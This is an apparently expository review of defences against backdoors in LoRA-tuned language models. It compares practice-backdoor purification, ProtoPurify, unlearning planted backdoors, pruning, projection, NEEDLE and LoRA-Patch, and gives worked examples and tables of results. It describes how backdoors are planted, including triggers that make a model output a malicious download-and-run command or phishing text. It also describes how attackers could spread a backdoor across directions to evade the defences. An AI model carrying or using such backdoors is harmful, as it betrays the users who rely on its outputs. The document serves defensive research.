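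| Llama 2 7B, refusals | 82.0% | 65.4% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, slanted sentiment | 52.4% | 17.6% | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2 13B, refusals | 87.7% | 82.8% | 12.9% | 26.5% |
| Mistral 7B, slanted sentiment | 57.8% | 29.8% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| CodeLlama 7B, inserted code | 67.4% | 15.7% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

(The paper prints 84.8% as the undefended average for refusals on the 13-billion-weight model, but its five figures average 87.7%.)

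The practice backdoors clearly help to choose the channels, because cutting channels at random works much worse, especially against refusals. On Mistral, though, cutting MLP channels alone left the ASR high, so Li and Kim also had to cut some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention module. In one test with the adapter alone, the ASR was 53% with two heads cut and 8% with eight.

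Besides clean data, the method needs two training runs per pair, so six pairs take 12 runs before the final fine-tuning. Each run is short, but the full-access version trains all the weights, so it needs as much memory as full fine-tuning. The adapter-only version needs much less memory, but it can't repair a poisoned base model.

The adapter-only version also makes large cuts, removing 35% of the MLP channels' updates on the smaller Llama 2 and 40% on the larger one. The last step can restore general abilities, because Alpaca covers them, but it can't be expected to restore a specialised skill such as writing radiology reports.

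### ProtoPurify and its reusable pool

Li and Kim's method starts from scratch for every suspect model. With ProtoPurify, which Chen and colleagues introduce in *Plato's Form*, the defender practises on planted backdoors once for each base model and reuses the results on any suspect model built from that base. Each repair then takes five to ten minutes without further training, which mainly helps someone with many models to repair.

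The defender starts from a clean base model and simulates many attacks on public datasets. For each attack, they train a poisoned model and a clean model from that base with the same settings, then subtract the clean model's weights from the poisoned model's. Chen and colleagues call the difference a backdoor vector. Their pool of vectors covers different datasets, attacks and trigger positions.

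Without the subtraction, the repair used the poisoned model's whole change from the base. On Emotion, the dataset of labelled Twitter messages, this destroyed the skill along with the backdoor, and accuracy fell to 6% against one attack. On film reviews, accuracy stayed near 80%, but the ASR was still between 46% and 74%.

The defender then averages the backdoor vectors from each dataset to get one prototype per dataset. Averaging should preserve the features that the attacks share and partly cancel those specific to single attacks. Using principal component analysis instead left an average ASR of about 17% on both Emotion and film reviews, compared with 10% for averaging. It did worse partly because it first subtracts the vectors' mean, which should contain the shared features.

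To repair a suspect model, the defender subtracts the base weights from the model's weights and picks the prototype that best matches the difference. For an unmerged LoRA adapter, the difference is sBA. The method leaves the lowest layers alone, because they handle basic features of language and editing them can make the model incoherent. It starts editing at the first layer where the match between the difference and the prototype rises sharply. On Llama 3 8B, this was layer 4 for Emotion and layer 6 for film reviews, so most of the 32 layers were open to editing.

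In each of those layers, the defender splits the suspect update into singular directions σ_i u_i v_iᵀ and compares each one with P, the matching part of the prototype:

c_i = |u_iᵀ P v_i|.

If c_i is well above the average for that matrix, the defender multiplies σ_i by 1 − α, where α is between 0.9 and 1. This removes at least 90% of the strength of each direction that resembles the practice backdoors and leaves the other directions unchanged.

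The toy adapter with two inputs and two outputs shows when this works. If its rows are (3, 0) and (0, 1), one direction turns cooking into recipes and the other turns "blue teapot" into quacks. If the prototype's rows are (0, 0) and (0, 2), c is 0 for the recipe direction and 2 for the quack direction, so the method weakens only the quack. But if the adapter's rows are (2, 1) and (1, 2), both directions mix recipes with quacks, and c is 1 for both, so the method has no basis for weakening one rather than the other.

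Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPurify on 40 combinations of two models (Llama 3 and Mistral), five classification datasets and four attacks. For each test they left out any prototype built from the dataset being tested. The ASR, usually close to 100% at first, fell to between 1.6% and 33.1%. It was below 10% in only 16 of the 40 cases, and some accuracy losses were larger than 3%, although they claim in the abstract that the ASR falls below 10% with losses under 3%. On Llama 3 with Emotion, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 86.1% against VPI, an attack that can use a topic as the trigger. VPI was also the hardest to remove, with an average ASR of about 17% after the repair, compared with 9% to 12% for the other three attacks.

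These are still good results for a method that needs no task data when it repairs a model. ProtoPurify also did little harm to models without a backdoor, lowering accuracy by 1.6 points on Emotion and 2.6 on film reviews. But it needs the clean base weights, both to build the pool and to isolate the suspect update, so it suits a poisoned adapter or a fully fine-tuned model whose original base is available. A defender whose base model is poisoned can't use it as designed, but Li and Kim's full-access version could still work.

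ProtoPurify's measurements partly support Li and Kim's finding about MLPs. For an attack that poisons training data and splits the trigger into parts, the match with the prototype was 0.107 higher than in a clean model for the MLPs, but only 0.004 higher for attention. For BadEdit, which edits weights directly, it was about 1.6 higher for both. A backdoor's location therefore depends partly on how the attacker planted it.

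### Planting a backdoor and then removing it

A defender can also plant a practice backdoor in the suspect model and then train the model to ignore its trigger, without working out which weights the backdoor changed. This is the same repair as overwriting a known trigger (OSFT), except that the defender chose the trigger. It helps against an unknown backdoor only if the training also weakens triggers that are not in the training data.

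Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether that happens. They tried to plant eight backdoors in each of six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. One backdoor switched the output to French and another to German. The others made it positive, negative, upper case, lower case, or one of two fixed sentences, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". They then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on ordinary web text, inserting that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the samples and leaving the text after it unchanged.

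In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French backdoor. Removing the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected the French one. The same training without any triggers left all the backdoors working, so the effect didn't come from ordinary forgetting.

Backdoors that produce a fixed sentence were much harder to remove indirectly. After Bouger and colleagues removed any of the other kinds, the "Bob" and "Alice" triggers still worked almost every time. The cooking assistant's "quack" is also a fixed output, so a defender who plants and removes a language switch might find that the "quack" backdoor still works.

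To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared how removing the target backdoor and removing another backdoor changed the model's internal signals. For each removal, they measured the average change in the signals of each attention head and MLP on prompts containing the target trigger. They then added up the absolute differences between the two removals to get a distance. If three components change by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 in one removal and by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 in the other, the distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3.

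The smaller this distance, the lower the ASR of the target trigger. Their rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.95 on the Llama and Qwen models. But the correlation is partly built into the measurement. If two removals both stop a trigger, the model will react to it in both cases roughly as it reacts to ordinary words, so the changes will look alike. A defender also can't use the distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because measuring it requires prompts that contain the trigger.

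The Gaperon models come closest to a real attack, because their developers planted the French and German switches during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the other kinds of backdoor later. On the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor they had added also weakened the two older ones. This is a small-scale version of the defence they propose, in which a defender plants a backdoor in a finished model and removes it to weaken an earlier one.

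The training used much more data than LoRA users would expect. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a 20-step removal processed about 84 million tokens. The experiments used continued pretraining, so they don't show whether a LoRA adapter trained on a few hundred examples would have the same effect.

Other researchers have built complete defences on the same idea. According to *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), BPO (Huang and colleagues, 2026) plants a known backdoor, then removes it through corrective training that also pushes many weights towards zero. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a known trigger as a stand-in for the unknown one, then trains the model to answer normally when the planted trigger appears.

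Xu and colleagues themselves use the procedure for an attack. In their experiments, an attacker planted a decoy backdoor and removed it with a deliberately small amount of training, and the original backdoor survived. Their model was a retriever, which finds documents for a language model to read, rather than a LoRA-tuned chat model. Given that difference and the limited training, the result doesn't show that BPO fails when a defender runs it in full. But it does show that removing the planted backdoor doesn't always remove the original, so a defender who sees that "red kettle" no longer produces "moo" can't conclude that "blue teapot" is harmless.

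### Keeping the planted backdoor

*P2P* (2025), short for "Poison-to-Poison", is for a defender who trains a model on data that may be poisoned. The defender plants a backdoor by adding a harmless trigger to a small part of the training data and giving those examples alternative labels. The backdoor stays in the model, and the defender triggers it on every input. In a film-review task, for example, the defender might add the word "verify" to some training reviews and label them A instead of "positive" and B instead of "negative". When the model is in use, the defender adds "verify" to every review and accepts only A or B as an answer.

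If the attacker taught the model to answer "blue teapot" with "positive", that answer is no longer available. *P2P* reports that the method significantly lowers the attack success rate (ASR) and preserves performance.

This works only if the attacker's trigger does not carry over to the new labels. It could carry over if some of the relabelled examples are poisoned. Relabelling a random tenth of Lelle's training examples would include two or three of the 25 poisoned ones on average, which is probably too few to plant a working backdoor.

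A more serious risk is that the model learns to translate labels. It might first classify a review as "positive" and then convert this to A. The attacker's trigger would still influence the first step, so the model would answer A. The defence therefore works best if the model learns to assign A or B directly from the text of the reviews.

Like an input filter, P2P leaves the attacker's backdoor in the weights. But the defender's backdoor only has to override the attacker's, so the two don't have to resemble each other inside the model.

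### The resemblance assumption

A defender who plants known backdoors to learn how to remove an unknown one doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, but must assume that the attacker's backdoor relies on much the same weights or internal signals as the planted ones. The triggers and responses can look quite different.

Li and Kim's main tests make this assumption easy to satisfy. In their illustration, the attacker's trigger is "BadMagic" and the response is "You are stupid!", while the practice triggers include "RedGhost" and "ColdDragon", with responses such as "You are trash!" and "You're worthless!". They also built a separate set of practice backdoors for each family of attacks, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which family to practise on.

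Tests in which the practice and real backdoors differ more are better evidence. The table shows what each test changed.

| Test | What stayed similar | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Kim, single trigger to three-part trigger | Slanted sentiment | Number of triggers in the prompt | ASR 60.0% → 5.0% |
| Li and Kim, sentiment to refusals | Attack method and kind of trigger | Target behaviour | ASR 98.8% → 84.3% |
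| Chen and colleagues, dataset left out | Attack methods | Task and labels | ASR after repair 1.6% to 33.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, classification to chat | Base model | Task, target behaviour and some attack methods | ASR after repair 6.0% to 9.0% |
| Bouger and colleagues, removing one of eight backdoors | Form of the trigger | Target behaviour and, on Gaperon, training stage | Some others suppressed, fixed sentences mostly not |

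The test on refusals is the clearest because it mainly changed the target behaviour. Channels chosen by practising on slanted sentiment barely helped against refusals, whereas practising on refusals brought the ASR down to 7.5%. Li and Kim conclude that the defender must practise on the same kind of task. The defender therefore still has to guess the general kind of misbehaviour, as with BEEAR, even though the paper's title describes purification "without prior knowledge". A defender could practise on sentiment, refusals and code together, but the paper doesn't test such a mixture against a kind of misbehaviour missing from it.

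ProtoPurify's results on chat models seem to suggest the opposite. Chen and colleagues built the prototypes from classification tasks and applied them to chat models with three kinds of backdoor, two of which, DTBA and AutoPoison, aren't among the four used in the classification tests. On Llama 3, the ASR fell from 59.5% to 8.5% for DTBA and from 80.0% to 6.5% for AutoPoison, with little loss of accuracy on clean prompts.

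This success may not depend on which directions the prototype picked. The base models were already good at chat, so cutting away most of the suspect update could remove the backdoor and still leave a capable model. Consistent with this, Mistral's accuracy under the DTBA attack rose from 55.0% to 87.5% after the repair, as it might if the model had moved back towards its base. A comparison with the unmodified base model, or with cutting the same number of random directions, would help to settle the question. The classification results are better evidence that the prototypes are selective, because the models kept most of the accuracy they had gained in training.

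Even there, the defence worked better with backdoor vectors from the suspect model's own task. When Chen and colleagues added these to the pool, the ASR fell by another 8.0 points on Emotion and 3.4 on film reviews, and accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points.

Bouger and colleagues vary the target behaviour more than the others do, but each of their triggers is a group of three unusual words. They acknowledge that the training may have taught the models to ignore any such group. That would help against a similar trigger but not against one based on a topic or a writing style. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) has the broadest design. It varies the trigger, behaviour, attack method, model family and model size, and includes backdoors planted by direct weight editing. It argues that these backdoors share an internal structure that a defence can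 use.

An attacker could still avoid the resemblance on purpose, by training the backdoor to use directions unlike the prototype's. This would be more dangerous than the attack Chen and colleagues tested, in which the attacker knows about ProtoPurify but only strengthens the backdoor's directions. Strengthening them by 20% left an average ASR of 8.6% on Emotion and 11.1% on film reviews after the repair, and strengthening them by 50% cut accuracy on Emotion to 48.3%. Bouger and colleagues warn of a similar attack on their own method, with backdoors designed to change the model's signals in ways that common removals don't reach.

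A defender can at least test how well a repair learned from planted backdoors works on a different kind. Before repairing the suspect model, they could plant one extra backdoor of another kind in a copy, leave it out of the set used to learn the repair, and measure its attack success rate after repairing the copy. If the extra backdoor survives, the attacker's may well survive too. Its removal would be encouraging, but only for the kinds of backdoor the defender thought to try.

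## Can the backdoor be cut out of the adapter or steered around?

A defender with a poisoned adapter and a trusted base model may not need practice backdoors, because the attacker's changes are all in the adapter, which changes the weights in only a few directions. Some recent defences find a direction that the backdoor uses and remove it from the weights. Another corrects the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing the weights. These methods take seconds or minutes, but the skill the adapter was trained to add uses the same directions, so removing the backdoor can damage that skill.

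### Pruning

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tried pruning on BERT models that label film reviews. In one version, they deleted attention heads, starting with those that had the smallest gradients on clean reviews, as long as accuracy stayed above 85%, and then fine-tuned the pruned model on about 60,000 clean reviews.

Pruning attention heads worked little better than fine-tuning at a higher learning rate. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the pruned model still labelled 31.7% of negative reviews as positive, compared with 41.7% after fine-tuning alone. Raising the learning rate, without any pruning, brought the figure down to 33.4%. When the trigger was a writing style, the best of six pruning methods and the higher learning rate both brought it to about 28%.

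In a LoRA adapter, the defender can delete smaller components called rank channels. The product BA is the sum of r channels, each made from one column of B and the matching row of A. Deleting a channel works well if it contains the whole backdoor and nothing else, but there may be no such channel, because many different sets of channels add up to the same BA.

Take the toy adapter with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), in which cooking leads to recipes with strength 3 and "blue teapot" leads to quacks with strength 1. It could have one channel for recipes and one for quacks. But its channels could also be these two matrices:

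- rows (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5)
- rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5)

They add up to the same adapter, and deleting either one halves both the recipes and the quacks.

Fu and Gao tested channel pruning on a rank-8 adapter for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, where the attack success rate (ASR) was 60.4% before pruning. Deleting the least active channel in every matrix lowered the ASR to 49.2%, and deleting the channel that reacted most to trigger-like text lowered it to 28.7%. Deleting the four least active channels, or the two most reactive ones, lowered it to 0%. However, a defender who can't trigger the backdoor can't know whether to delete one channel, two or four.

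Even deleting two channels at random lowered the attack success rate to 5.4%. This backdoor was evidently easy to disrupt, so removing it with a more careful method is only modest evidence that the method works.

### Projecting out one direction

Projection removes a direction from the adapter's output even if several channels contribute to it. If u is a list of numbers of length 1 that points in the backdoor's direction, the new B is

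B' = (I − uuᵀ)B,

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing by itself. The term uuᵀB is the part of B that writes along u, and the formula subtracts it. Afterwards the adapter can't move the layer's output along u, whatever the input. A and the base weights stay as they were.

How much projection damages the skill depends on the angle between u and the directions the skill uses. A useful signal at right angles to u loses nothing. But suppose u = (1, 0) and the signal is (0.8, 0.6), which also has length 1. Projection sets the first number to zero and leaves (0, 0.6), so the signal's squared length drops by 64%, from 1 to 0.36.

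The same thing happens in the harder toy adapter, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). "Blue teapot" produces the output (1, 2), and cooking produces (2, 1). The cosine between these outputs is 0.8. If the defender projects out the direction of (1, 2), "blue teapot" produces nothing and cooking produces (1.2, −0.6). Recipe is still the stronger output for cooking, although its strength has fallen from 2 to 1.2. Deleting the adapter's weaker singular direction had left recipe and quack tied, so removing the direction of the trigger's output works better here.

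To find u in a real adapter, Fu and Gao do the following:

1. Take 12 clean instructions, such as a request to back up a database, and six suffixes to add to them. The suffixes may include the real trigger if the defender knows it.
2. For each of the 72 pairs, measure how much the suffix changes the adapter's output in each matrix it adapts.
3. Subtract the average of the 72 changes, and take the strongest singular direction of what remains as u.
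4. Replace B with (I − uuᵀ)B, using a separate u for each matrix.

Subtracting the average discards any change that all the suffixes cause equally. The method therefore relies on the suffixes moving the output by different amounts along the backdoor's direction.

The separate directions are necessary. When Fu and Gao used one shared direction for all matrices of the same output size, the ASR fell only from 60.4% to 24.2%. When they projected out random directions, the ASR rose to 72.9%.

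They planted the backdoor by mixing 50 poisoned examples into 1,000 technical instructions. The trigger was a short code comment, and the target output was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. For testing, they combined 12 instructions with 20 suffixes, which included the exact trigger, close variants of it and unrelated text such as "hello". The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after projection.

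| Model | Exact trigger, before | 20 suffixes, before | 20 suffixes, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 60.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 4-bit weights | 100% | 34.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, 4-bit weights | 100% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit weights | 100% | 12.9% | 0% |
| InternLM2.5 1.8B, 4-bit weights | 100% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Spark-X2.6 4B, 4-bit weights | 100% | 17.5% | 16.2% |

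Only 12 of the 240 queries contain the exact trigger, so a backdoor that responds to nothing else scores 5% in the middle column. The low figures there therefore don't mean that the backdoors were weak. The smallest model had learned to respond to many similar suffixes, while most of the larger ones were more selective.

The 240 queries reuse the instructions that the defender used to calculate u, so Fu and Gao also tested the smallest model on 1,000 queries built from 50 new instructions, where the ASR fell from 70.3% to 0%. The whole procedure took less than five seconds on a laptop's graphics processor.

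### Which layers matter

Projection also tests Li and Kim's finding that a backdoor sits mainly in the MLPs. In the smallest Qwen model, projecting only the MLPs brought the ASR to 0%, while projecting only the attention matrices left it at 46.2%. But the MLP projection changed the adapter much more. When Fu and Gao scaled each edit to the same total size, editing only the MLPs left an ASR of 30.4%, while editing only the last eight of the model's 24 layers left 12.5%.

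At the same total size, projecting only the first eight layers raised the ASR from 60.4% to 70.8%. When only early or middle layers were edited, the model also produced the malicious command on up to 66.7% of clean prompts, compared with 8.3% before. A defender who edits only part of an adapter to protect its skill could therefore make it more dangerous.

### Projecting from both sides

Fu and Gao attribute a two-sided version of projection to another paper by Li and Kim, *Backdoor Purification for LoRA-Tuned LLMs via Null-Space Projection* (2026). As they describe it, the method replaces the adapter's update ΔW with

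ΔW' = (I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ).

The columns of U are the output directions to remove, and the columns of V are the input directions. The left-hand factor stops the adapter from producing the backdoor's output, and the right-hand factor stops it from responding to the trigger.

The effect of two-sided projection depends heavily on which directions U and V contain. If U contains only u₁ and V only v₁, the strongest singular directions of ΔW, the left-hand factor already deletes the whole term σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ and leaves nothing along v₁ for the right-hand factor to remove. Two-sided projection is then equivalent to deleting the strongest singular direction.

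Projection can do more when the directions come from the trigger's effects. In the toy adapter with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the teapot trigger is the input (0, 1). Projecting out that input direction removes the quack and leaves cooking with its full output of (2, 1), because cooking and the teapot are separate inputs. In a real model, the words of a trigger share features with ordinary text, and the defender must know the trigger to find its input direction.

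Fu and Gao tested two-sided projection with two sets of directions, one from the singular value decomposition and one from suffix effects. Either set reduced the attack success rate to 0% on 12 triggered prompts. These figures come from Fu and Gao's own reimplementation, not from Li and Kim.

### Why "thank you" can stand in for the trigger

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* shows that the defender may not need the trigger to find u. Fu and Gao trained an adapter with three triggers, each of which produced a different malicious reply. They then calculated u using only polite Chinese phrases, such as those for "thank you" and "please". Projection lowered the ASR for the three real triggers from 94.4% to 0%. On 1,000 queries with the 20 suffixes, the ASR fell from 61.8% to 0%.

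The explanation is that B stretches some directions more than others. When any suffix changes a layer's input, A compresses the change into r numbers, called δ, and B turns these into a change in the output. If B's largest singular value is much bigger than the rest, almost every output change points roughly along the same direction, whether the suffix was a trigger or a "thank you".

Fu and Gao express this as a bound on the angle θ between the output change and B's strongest output direction:

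tan θ ≤ (σ₂ / σ₁) × (size of the rest of δ ÷ size of δ's part along v₁).

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are B's two largest singular values, and v₁ is the input direction B stretches most. Suppose σ₁ is 3, σ₂ is 2, and δ has one unit each along v₁ and the second singular direction. Before B acts, δ is 45 degrees from v₁. B scales the two components to 3 and 2, so tan θ is 2/3 and the angle shrinks to about 34 degrees.

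Combining many suffixes strengthens the effect because the strongest singular direction depends on squared sizes. If the suffixes vary equally and independently along the two directions, their effects after B are in the ratio 9 to 4, so the calculation returns B's strongest direction.

In the Qwen adapter with the code-comment trigger, the median ratio of σ₂ to σ₁ was about 0.67, as in this example. The direction calculated from polite phrases had a median cosine of 0.92 with B's strongest direction, compared with 0.88 for the direction calculated from a set of suffixes that included the real trigger.

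Fu and Gao report that the bound held for all 11,880 combinations of matrix and prompt they checked, but it had to hold because it follows from the algebra for any B. The typical bound was also loose, allowing an angle of about 63 degrees. The close alignment of the directions once the 72 changes were combined is more informative.

The algebra explains why polite phrases lead the defender to B's strongest direction, but not why removing that direction should disable the backdoor, as it did in the experiments.

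One possible reason is that different backdoors use the same mechanism to switch the model from answering normally to producing a fixed text. Fu and Gao found some support for this in an adapter with two unrelated backdoors, one that wrote a malicious command and another that wrote a phishing message. A single direction accounted for 81% of the variation in the suffixes' effects, and removing that direction stopped both backdoors.

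Cutting an adapter's strongest direction may also remove the backdoor simply by weakening everything the adapter does. Deleting the strongest singular direction without running any prompts also brought the ASR to 0%, though it changed the weights nearly twice as much as projection did. The calculation also finds a strong direction in a clean adapter, so projection can remove part of a harmless skill.

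### When one direction isn't enough

Polite phrases worked less well against some other kinds of trigger. The table gives the ASR before and after removing one direction per matrix, and how closely the direction from polite phrases matched the strongest direction in B.

| Trigger | Before | After | Median cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code comment at the end | 100% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Ordinary business phrases | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
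| Clause at the start or in the middle | 83.3% | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| Sentence with a double negative | 100% | 54.2% | 0.93 |
| Two clauses, of which one often worked alone | 100% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Two clauses that worked only together | 25.0% | 0% | 0.93 |

Projection clearly failed on the double negative. Fu and Gao suggest that this backdoor uses several rank channels because the trigger rewrites the whole sentence. The cosine did not predict the failure, since it was as high for the double negative as for the triggers that projection disabled. A high cosine shows only that the defender has found B's strongest direction, and the backdoor may still work without that direction.

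Removing six of the eight directions from both B and A lowered the attack success rate to 0% for every trigger in the table. It also left at most two directions per matrix for the skill. In the adapter with the code-comment trigger, it reduced the size of B by about two-thirds.

Projection failed differently on Spark-X2.6. The trigger was the same code comment that projection disabled in the other models, but the ASR on the exact trigger was still 100% after projection. Fu and Gao ruled out a poisoned base model by setting B to zero, which stopped the backdoor. A badly measured direction was also an unlikely cause, because the suffixes produced changes about as consistent as those in Qwen.

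They then scaled down the whole adapter, as a defender does by mixing a poisoned model with its clean base. The ASR was 91.7% at 70% of the adapter's original strength, 25% at 50%, and 0% at 30%. They conclude that the Spark adapter spreads the backdoor redundantly over all eight channels.

This may be right, but turning down the whole adapter shrinks every direction at once, so it can't show how many of them the backdoor uses. Projecting out two directions, then three, and so on would test this more directly. The experiment suggests that turning down the adapter is a simple fallback when projection fails, although the defender needs some way to detect the failure.

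An attacker might try to produce such a failure on purpose. Fu and Gao simulated an attacker who occasionally projected out the strongest direction while training the backdoor, to force it into other directions. The exact trigger still worked every time before the defence, and projection then reduced the ASR to 0%. When the attacker projected out the strongest direction every 30 training steps, the model didn't learn the backdoor at all. An attacker could instead train the backdoor to use all the directions about equally. That would be a harder test, because the Spark adapter may have done so by accident.

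### When the skill and the backdoor overlap

In the two-dimensional example, projection removed 64% of the useful signal's squared length. Fu and Gao measured the corresponding figure in the small Qwen model. For each adapted matrix, they calculated the squared cosine between the main direction of the suffixes' effects and the main direction of the adapter's output on clean prompts. The average over 165 matrices was 0.547, so projecting out the backdoor's direction removes, on average, a little over half of the main clean direction's squared length. Two random directions in an eight-dimensional space would average 0.125.

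Some of this overlap may come from the same stretching that makes polite phrases useful. B pushes the effects of almost any input, including clean prompts, towards its strongest direction. A high overlap therefore shows that the backdoor and the skill both have much of their output along that direction, but it doesn't prove that both depend on it.

Direct tests of the skill are more informative. Fu and Gao trained an adapter to begin its replies with a fixed heading, which the backdoor replaced with a malicious one. The base model never wrote the heading. With the adapter, the model wrote it in 100% of replies before any defence, 86% after projection, and 94% when the four least active channels were deleted instead. Both methods reduced the ASR from 25% to 0%. With only 50 test prompts, the difference between 86% and 94% could be chance, but most of the skill clearly survived both times.

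The 300 multiple-choice questions are a much weaker test of the skill. The purified model answered 38.3% correctly and the base model without any adapter answered 38.7%, so a defender who deleted the whole adapter would have got about the same score.

Another way to reduce the damage is to compare the suspect update with the directions that ordinary training uses, and remove parts that depart from them. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) does this for models that take images as well as text, building a "pseudo-benign" set of directions for the comparison. In one test of a LoRA-tuned LLaVA model with 7 billion weights, the ASR fell from 100% to 0%, and a score for performance on clean inputs fell only from 124.4 to 123.5.

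*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* also considers an attacker who penalises any change outside the ordinary directions, so that the defence has nothing unusual to find. When the penalty was strong, the backdoor mostly failed even without a defence, with an attack success rate of at most 5.5%.

### NEEDLE and the directions it protects

A defender can also specify directions that an edit must not change. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) protect the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. They found that a backdoor's direction overlaps with these refusal directions. In one test on Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, removing only the backdoor's direction raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points.

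Their method, NEEDLE, requires the trigger but not the clean base model. It edits the full weights rather than the adapter, so a defender who has received only a merged model can use it. It finds the backdoor's direction b by comparing the model's internal signals with and without the trigger. It then finds four refusal directions, the columns of R, by comparing replies that refuse harmful requests with replies that comply. The edit to an output matrix W is

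W' = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², with u = (I − RRᵀ)b.

Here u is the component of b orthogonal to all the refusal directions. The edit removes everything W writes along b. It changes W's output only along u, so the output along the refusal directions stays the same.

Take b = (1, 0) and a single protected direction (0.8, 0.6). Then u is (0.36, −0.48), and its squared length is 0.36. The edit turns an output of (1, 0) into

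(1, 0) − (0.36, −0.48) / 0.36 = (0, 1.33).

The backdoor's part is now zero, and the part along the protected direction is still 0.8 (0.8 × 1 before, 0.6 × 1.33 after). But the output is longer, and this side effect grows with the overlap between b and the protected directions. If b lay entirely within the protected directions, u would be zero and no edit could remove the backdoor's part while leaving the protected part unchanged.

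NEEDLE edits the middle and late layers in order. Editing one layer changes the input to later layers, so NEEDLE remeasures the signals after each edit and adds a small correction to keep the refusal signals close to their original values.

Kim and colleagues used LoRA to plant six backdoors in each of two models. The backdoors produced insults, refusals or computer code containing a secret key. The table gives the average ASR over the six.

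| Defence | Needs the trigger | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| Li and Kim's practice backdoors | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Overwriting the trigger (OSFT) | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

NEEDLE lowered general ability by less than 1% on average, while CROW succeeded on Gemma but lowered general ability by almost 15%. The fair comparison for NEEDLE is with OSFT, since both need the trigger, but their average ASRs are misleading. On the eight backdoors that produced insults or refusals, OSFT left an ASR of at most 1% and did better than NEEDLE on seven. Its average was worse because it left an ASR of between 84% and 92% on the four code backdoors.

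The choice of data probably explains that failure. Kim and colleagues ran OSFT on general Alpaca instructions with the trigger inserted, but used coding prompts to find NEEDLE's direction for the code backdoors. OSFT might have removed those backdoors too if they had run it on coding prompts.

NEEDLE's main advantage is that it changes the model less. Removing the refusal backdoors with OSFT raised the share of harmful responses by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 with NEEDLE. But these backdoors were also the hardest for NEEDLE to remove, with an ASR of up to 15.5% on Qwen. The backdoor's output was a refusal, so NEEDLE was protecting some of the signals it needed to remove.

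Fu and Gao report much worse results for NEEDLE on a LoRA adapter, but they tested an adapted version that protects the adapter's main clean direction instead of the refusal directions. Their version also uses an ordinary projection along u, which doesn't set the backdoor's component along b to zero. In the example above, this projection turns (1, 0) into (0.64, 0.48), leaving 64% of the backdoor's strength along b.

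Because the measured overlap was 0.547, the adaptation left more than half of the squared length of the backdoor's main direction in place. The ASR was still 27.5% on the 240 queries and 33.5% on the 1,000. Protecting an overlapping direction can therefore protect the backdoor too. This result doesn't show that the published NEEDLE would fail, because its formula removes the backdoor's direction completely unless the overlap is total. NEEDLE might instead change a low-rank adapter too much, since the adapter has only eight directions in which to compensate.

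### Steering around the backdoor

LoRA-Patch, the steering method, relies on the model's refusal direction, which Huo and colleagues calculate in each layer as

r = average signal on harmful requests − average signal on harmless ones.

The direction r is calculated for the trusted base model and again with the suspect adapter attached. In the late layers of Llama 3.1, a clean adapter changed r only moderately, while five backdoored adapters changed it much more.

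The patch combines the two directions. Let b be the base model's refusal direction and c the suspect model's, both scaled to length 1. Subtract from c the part that lies along b, and scale what is left to length 1 to get ô. In each of the last eight layers, LoRA-Patch then replaces the signal h with

h' = h + α_b b + α_o ô,

where α_b is 1.1 and α_o is 0.6. If b is (1, 0) and c is (0.8, 0.6), what is left of c is (0, 0.6), so ô is (0, 1) and the patch adds (1.1, 0.6) to every signal.

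The patch adds the same vector for every prompt, with or without a trigger, so in effect it makes the model more likely to refuse in general, although Huo and colleagues describe it as realigning the adapter with the base model. The second push is also the same size whether the adapter has turned the refusal direction by one degree or by forty, because ô always has length 1.

LoRA-Patch was tested on rank-32 adapters that solve school mathematics problems and comply with harmful requests when triggered. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), followed by accuracy on those problems, averaged over five attacks. The pruning method, Wanda, deletes 30% of the weights in each linear layer, choosing those that are small and receive weak signals.

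| Defence | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% / 72.3% | 73.7% / 70.6% | 78.2% / 59.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 300 examples | 78.4% / 69.4% | 72.7% / 69.5% | 78.6% / 58.9% |
| Pruning (Wanda) | 80.2% / 71.9% | 75.0% / 68.7% | 75.8% / 59.1% |
| CROW | 74.6% / 69.6% | 71.7% / 70.4% | 78.6% / 56.7% |
| LoRA-Patch | 39.0% / 70.3% | 40.2% / 69.2% | 50.1% / 57.4% |

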